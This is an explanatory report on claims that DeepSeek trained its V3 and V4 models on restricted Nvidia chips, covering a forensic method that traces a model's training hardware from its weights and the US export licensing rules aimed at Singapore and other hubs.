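On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official made the claim on the government's behalf, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) notes that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond.

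The location is the most important part of that statement. Nobody has reported a license for Blackwells in China, so if DeepSeek's were in Inner Mongolia, somebody broke US export law. If they were in a foreign company's data center abroad, DeepSeek could have rented them without a license.

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had taken the second route, gaining access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, China Money Network reports. So even if a Chinese company built a model with Blackwells, the chips weren't necessarily smuggled.

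### Traces of the hardware in DeepSeek's models

All of these claims relied on people whom outsiders couldn't question. In April 2025, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, but warned that it was difficult to tell from a finished model what hardware had produced it.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, and his nonprofit, Unemployment Labs, found a way to do part of this. They published it on November 12, 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method requires only a model's weights (its parameters), which DeepSeek lets anyone download.

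Every weight needs a value before training begins. Software produces these values with a random number generator, but the numbers only look random. They are determined by an initial input called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers.

A GPU fills in the starting values of a model's weights by dividing the job among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own fixed sequence of numbers and writes them at regular intervals through the list of weights. The interval depends on the number of threads, which depends on how many processor cores the chip has. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the figure as 2,048 threads per core for a large model.

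In simplified form, the first thread on a Hopper chip writes its first number at position 1 and its second at position 270,337. On a B200, which has more cores, the second number goes at position 303,105. The numbers are the same on both chips, but their arrangement shows how many cores the chip has.

| Nvidia chips | Cores | Threads | DeepSeek models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
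| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

Training then changes most of the weights, so nobody can read the arrangement directly from them. But a few weights barely change, such as those for pieces of text that never came up in training, and the others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. The researchers tried different seeds and thread counts until they found the combination that best reproduced these traces. They then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights they had kept out of the search. For V4-Flash, they also generated the starting values on a real Blackwell chip and confirmed the match.

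A search this large will turn up some strong matches by luck. The researchers went through about 6 trillion combinations and calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. Six recent Chinese models, including the two V4 models, matched Blackwell. The strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test the researchers reported reached 20 sigma, so luck is not a serious explanation for these matches.

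A flaw in the method could produce a strong match for the wrong reason, so checks against known hardware matter more than the sigma values. Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models examined, and the method's results matched every time. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since a method that was wrong one time in ten would still pass all 24 checks about 8% of the time. It also helps that the latest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others matched Hopper, which shows that the method doesn't label every new Chinese model as Blackwell.

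The researchers found one other explanation. An AMD chip, the MI300X, could produce the same arrangement if configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. AMD and Nvidia chips perform one calculation slightly differently, so the researchers checked 377 values in V4-Flash where the results would differ. Owen writes that 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but DeepSeek would have had to configure an entire AMD cluster in an unusual way to produce that result. The MI300X also needs a US license for export to China, so DeepSeek would be using restricted hardware even if this explanation were correct.

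No independent group appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal yet. The weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the search.

The analysis identifies only the chip that produced the models' starting values, and DeepSeek could in principle have created those on one system and trained on another. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also call the models "Blackwell-trained" in their main findings, which is stronger than their evidence. However, a company with Blackwells would have little reason to use them only for the first step.

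They also estimated how many chips DeepSeek would have needed, assuming it trained on the same hardware. Their best estimates are 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, but the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The V4 estimates are consistent with The Information's "several thousand", but the ranges are wide enough to fit many other figures.

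The weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. The analysis therefore supports the February 2026 official's claim about the type of chip, but it can't test the claim about Inner Mongolia. It also only partly fits the smuggling story. The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers, such as those built around the B200, because the large GB200 racks were harder to move. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, but V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. DeepSeek may have had more than one source of Blackwells, possibly including a rented data center.

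For V3, the method can't settle the original accusation, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores and leave the same trace. It therefore can't distinguish a lawful cluster of H800s from a smuggled cluster of H100s.

The best technical argument that DeepSeek told the truth about V3 is the model's design. CSIS's *DeepSeek* cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's engineering improvements suit the H800 particularly well. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to work around the H800's slower links between chips. The University of Virginia team also calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the efficiency it reported on 2,048 H800s.

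That makes it more likely than not that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. This doesn't contradict Reuters' three sources, because DeepSeek could have used H100s for other work.

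## How did the allegations feed the case for licensing exports to Singapore and other hubs?

The DeepSeek allegations gave American lawmakers an argument for licensing chip exports to Singapore, but the Biden administration had already written a license requirement that covered Singapore two weeks before the dispute began. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and imposed a different one in November 2026. By then the pressure came mostly from the Megaspeed affair and from Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

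### The first attempt at licensing

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with some exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, got the easiest terms. Singapore was in a middle tier with most of the world.

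A company in that tier could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Larger orders would have counted toward a national quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless the buyer qualified as a trusted data center operator. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

The regulations already included a license requirement for Singapore when John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the national security adviser about DeepSeek on January 29, 2025. They asked for strict licensing of exports to countries like Singapore unless those countries were willing to crack down on transshipment to China. This condition was new because the Diffusion Rule sorted countries mainly by how close their ties to the United States were, while the two lawmakers wanted Singapore's treatment to depend on what it did about smuggling.

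That April, the House Select Committee repeated the case for licensing and closer checks on end users in its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report's evidence about Singapore was weak, but its proposals don't depend on DeepSeek's guilt. If chips are easy to divert through a hub, that is a reason to check buyers there whoever the customer is.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In practice, Singapore companies therefore never needed licenses under it.

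BIS took a year to settle one consequence of that decision. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance confirming that advanced chips still needed a license if the buyer or its parent had its headquarters in China, even if the buyer was in a country like Malaysia. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 announcement had created an opening for such buyers. A BIS spokesperson said the requirement had been in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). BIS has the better legal argument because, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains, the requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule didn't affect it. But exporters had reason to be confused, and the fact that BIS had to reaffirm the requirement after a year suggests that some of them probably hadn't been following it.

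### Proposals that came in between

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft would also have formally ended the Diffusion Rule and given American companies a way to keep shipping there. The reported draft did not cover Singapore, although the DeepSeek story had made it the best-known suspected route for diverted chips less than six months earlier. Malaysia responded within days by requiring its own permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

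Senator Tom Cotton proposed a different approach in the Chip Security Act, which he introduced in May 2025. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi backed a House version. As introduced, the bill would require sellers to equip restricted chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. This addresses a weakness of licensing, because BIS approves a sale before delivery and may not find out if the buyer later ships the servers elsewhere.

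### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let the department skip the usual round of public comment beforehand (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the rule.

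The first of its two main license requirements applies to anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) classes these as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. The requirement excludes chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, provided the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

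The second requirement depends on who uses the chips and applies to data centers in any foreign country. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case.

| Transaction | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
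|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys H100s | License required since November 2023 | License required |
| A Singapore company buys H100s for use in Singapore | No license in practice | License required |
| A US cloud company sends H100s to its own Singapore data center | No license in practice | No license, but reports required, unless it serves Chinese companies above the threshold |
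| A foreign data center rents a large cluster to a Chinese company | Generally no license | License required |

The destination requirement depends on where goods are shipped, not where they are invoiced, so it would not cover most of the sales that Nvidia used to list under Singapore.

Morrison Foerster explains that operators can't avoid the data center requirement by spreading one cluster over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centers that share work over a network. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on large Chinese customers after receiving the chips, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

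This part of the rule reverses a long-standing position. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export of the hardware, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that position, DeepSeek could probably have rented Blackwells abroad for V4 without breaking US rules. Even that is now in some doubt, because Morrison Foerster say the new rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

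### How big a cluster needs a license?

A data center crosses the line when it gives these companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Spheron, a cloud provider, lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives:

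- **one H100:** 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- **the threshold:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
- **DeepSeek's disclosed cluster:** 2,048 × 15,832 = about 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold

The last line uses the H100's score for the H800, whose slower links to other chips don't affect its TPP.

A foreign data center would therefore need a license to rent DeepSeek a cluster like the one it described for V3, or one big enough for V4. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so the threshold is roughly 333 chips, and even the lowest estimate for V4-Pro (750 Blackwells) is more than twice that.

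But the threshold limits a cluster's size, not how long a customer can use it. On 757 H100s, just under the limit, V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours would take about five months instead of eight weeks, if the work ran as efficiently as on the larger cluster. So a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone applying for a license. However, five months is a long time in this industry, and the newest models need far more computing.

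### What prompted the rule?

BIS names neither DeepSeek nor Megaspeed in the rule's summary and opening explanation, or in its announcement (BIS, 2026). In the announcement, it says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Moolenaar had cited DeepSeek when he asked for licensing in January 2025, but he mentions neither DeepSeek nor Singapore in his statement welcoming the rule (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

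Concern about remote access was growing well before November. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called such access a "path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips, and noted that Congress was considering a bill to bring some of it under export controls. Most of what is new in the rule responds to this concern, which holds even if no chips were smuggled, because the rentals were generally legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the Malaysian data centers serving Chinese companies largely resulted from a system that the US government chose.

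Megaspeed better explains the rule's timing. On November 8, the press disclosed an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, formerly Megaspeed's top executive. He resigned on November 12, and the Commerce Department announced the rule on November 16. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, described the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The department also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

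The scandal can't explain the whole rule, though. The rule runs to 132 pages, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it long-awaited before it appeared. Its basic design also resembles the 2025 draft for Malaysia and Thailand. Judging by the sequence of events, I think Singapore was added because Megaspeed is based there, but officials haven't explained why they added it.

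DeepSeek therefore played a fairly small role. Its case helped make Singapore a subject of debate in Congress. In June 2025 an official claimed that it was seeking remote access to data centers in Southeast Asia, which foreshadowed the new controls. The evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells for V4 came out only four days before the announcement, too late to have shaped the rule much.

### Would licenses stop diversion?

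The main argument for licensing exports to hubs is that BIS can check the buyer before the chips leave. Until November 2026, a Singapore reseller could order servers by telling the supplier who would use them, and the US government might never hear of the sale. Singapore's fraud case is about alleged lies to suppliers about who would use the servers. Under the new rule, someone must also tell BIS who the end user is, and BIS can refuse the sale.

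SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of the chips went through Singapore.

A smuggler who lies to Dell can also lie to BIS on a license application. An application for the phantom data center that The Information's sources described might have looked convincing. Licenses should therefore work best against resellers with no plausible use for what they order, and less well against a rich buyer willing to build a facility for show. Catching such a buyer takes repeated inspections or chips that can report their location.

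Critics also doubt that BIS has enough staff to review the applications properly. The exclusion for American companies reduces that workload. Nvidia says nearly all the data center computing revenue it billed to Singapore was for US-based customers, and if their share of the chips that actually go to the five countries is similar, most shipments won't need a license. But staffing may not be the worst problem, because more reviewers wouldn't have helped if interference from the top stalled Commerce's smuggling investigations, as CBS News reported.

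Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says the exclusion creates a two-tier market in Singapore, where local operators need licenses but Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't. That is true of the destination requirement, but the American companies still need licenses to serve large Chinese customers. A local company that has no Chinese customers and has done nothing wrong may still face delays that its American competitors avoid. Singapore's government says it is talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for them with US officials.

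AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure overstates the harm to bystanders, because a delayed deal may still go ahead and some of the lost business is presumably the large-scale renting to Chinese companies that the rule is supposed to stop. The delays and cancellations do show that the rule is having an effect before the February deadline.

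Betz reported in mid-November that Nvidia had halted AI chip shipments to China. The halt concerned direct sales that already needed licenses, so it is not part of that effect. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, arguing that broad licensing would weaken American competitiveness. The same objection applies less strongly to the new rule because the rule names five countries instead of covering the whole world.

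A shorter list makes it easier for smugglers to move, because a reseller who loses access to chips in Singapore can set up in a country that isn't on the list. BIS has tried to anticipate this by letting the commerce secretary add countries and by threatening import restrictions and stricter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. But someone has to notice the new route first, and the US took almost two years to act on Singapore after officials started asking about it.

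Renting is harder to move to another country because the data center requirement isn't limited to the five countries. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may respond by training their models in China and running them in foreign data centers. If so, the rule could make smuggled chips more valuable, since a company that used to rent Blackwells legally in Malaysia would now need them in China.

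Singapore's home affairs ministry also says it repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own inquiries and got little, especially over Super Micro, Garekar reports. This weakens the claim that Singapore was unwilling to act, though it doesn't make licensing a bad idea. By the time the rule came out, Singapore was already prosecuting people and companies over the server sales. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed sparing countries that cracked down on transshipment, but BIS judges countries by the risk of diversion, so a country can prosecute smugglers and still fail the test. BIS will need Singapore's cooperation to check what license holders do with their chips after they arrive.
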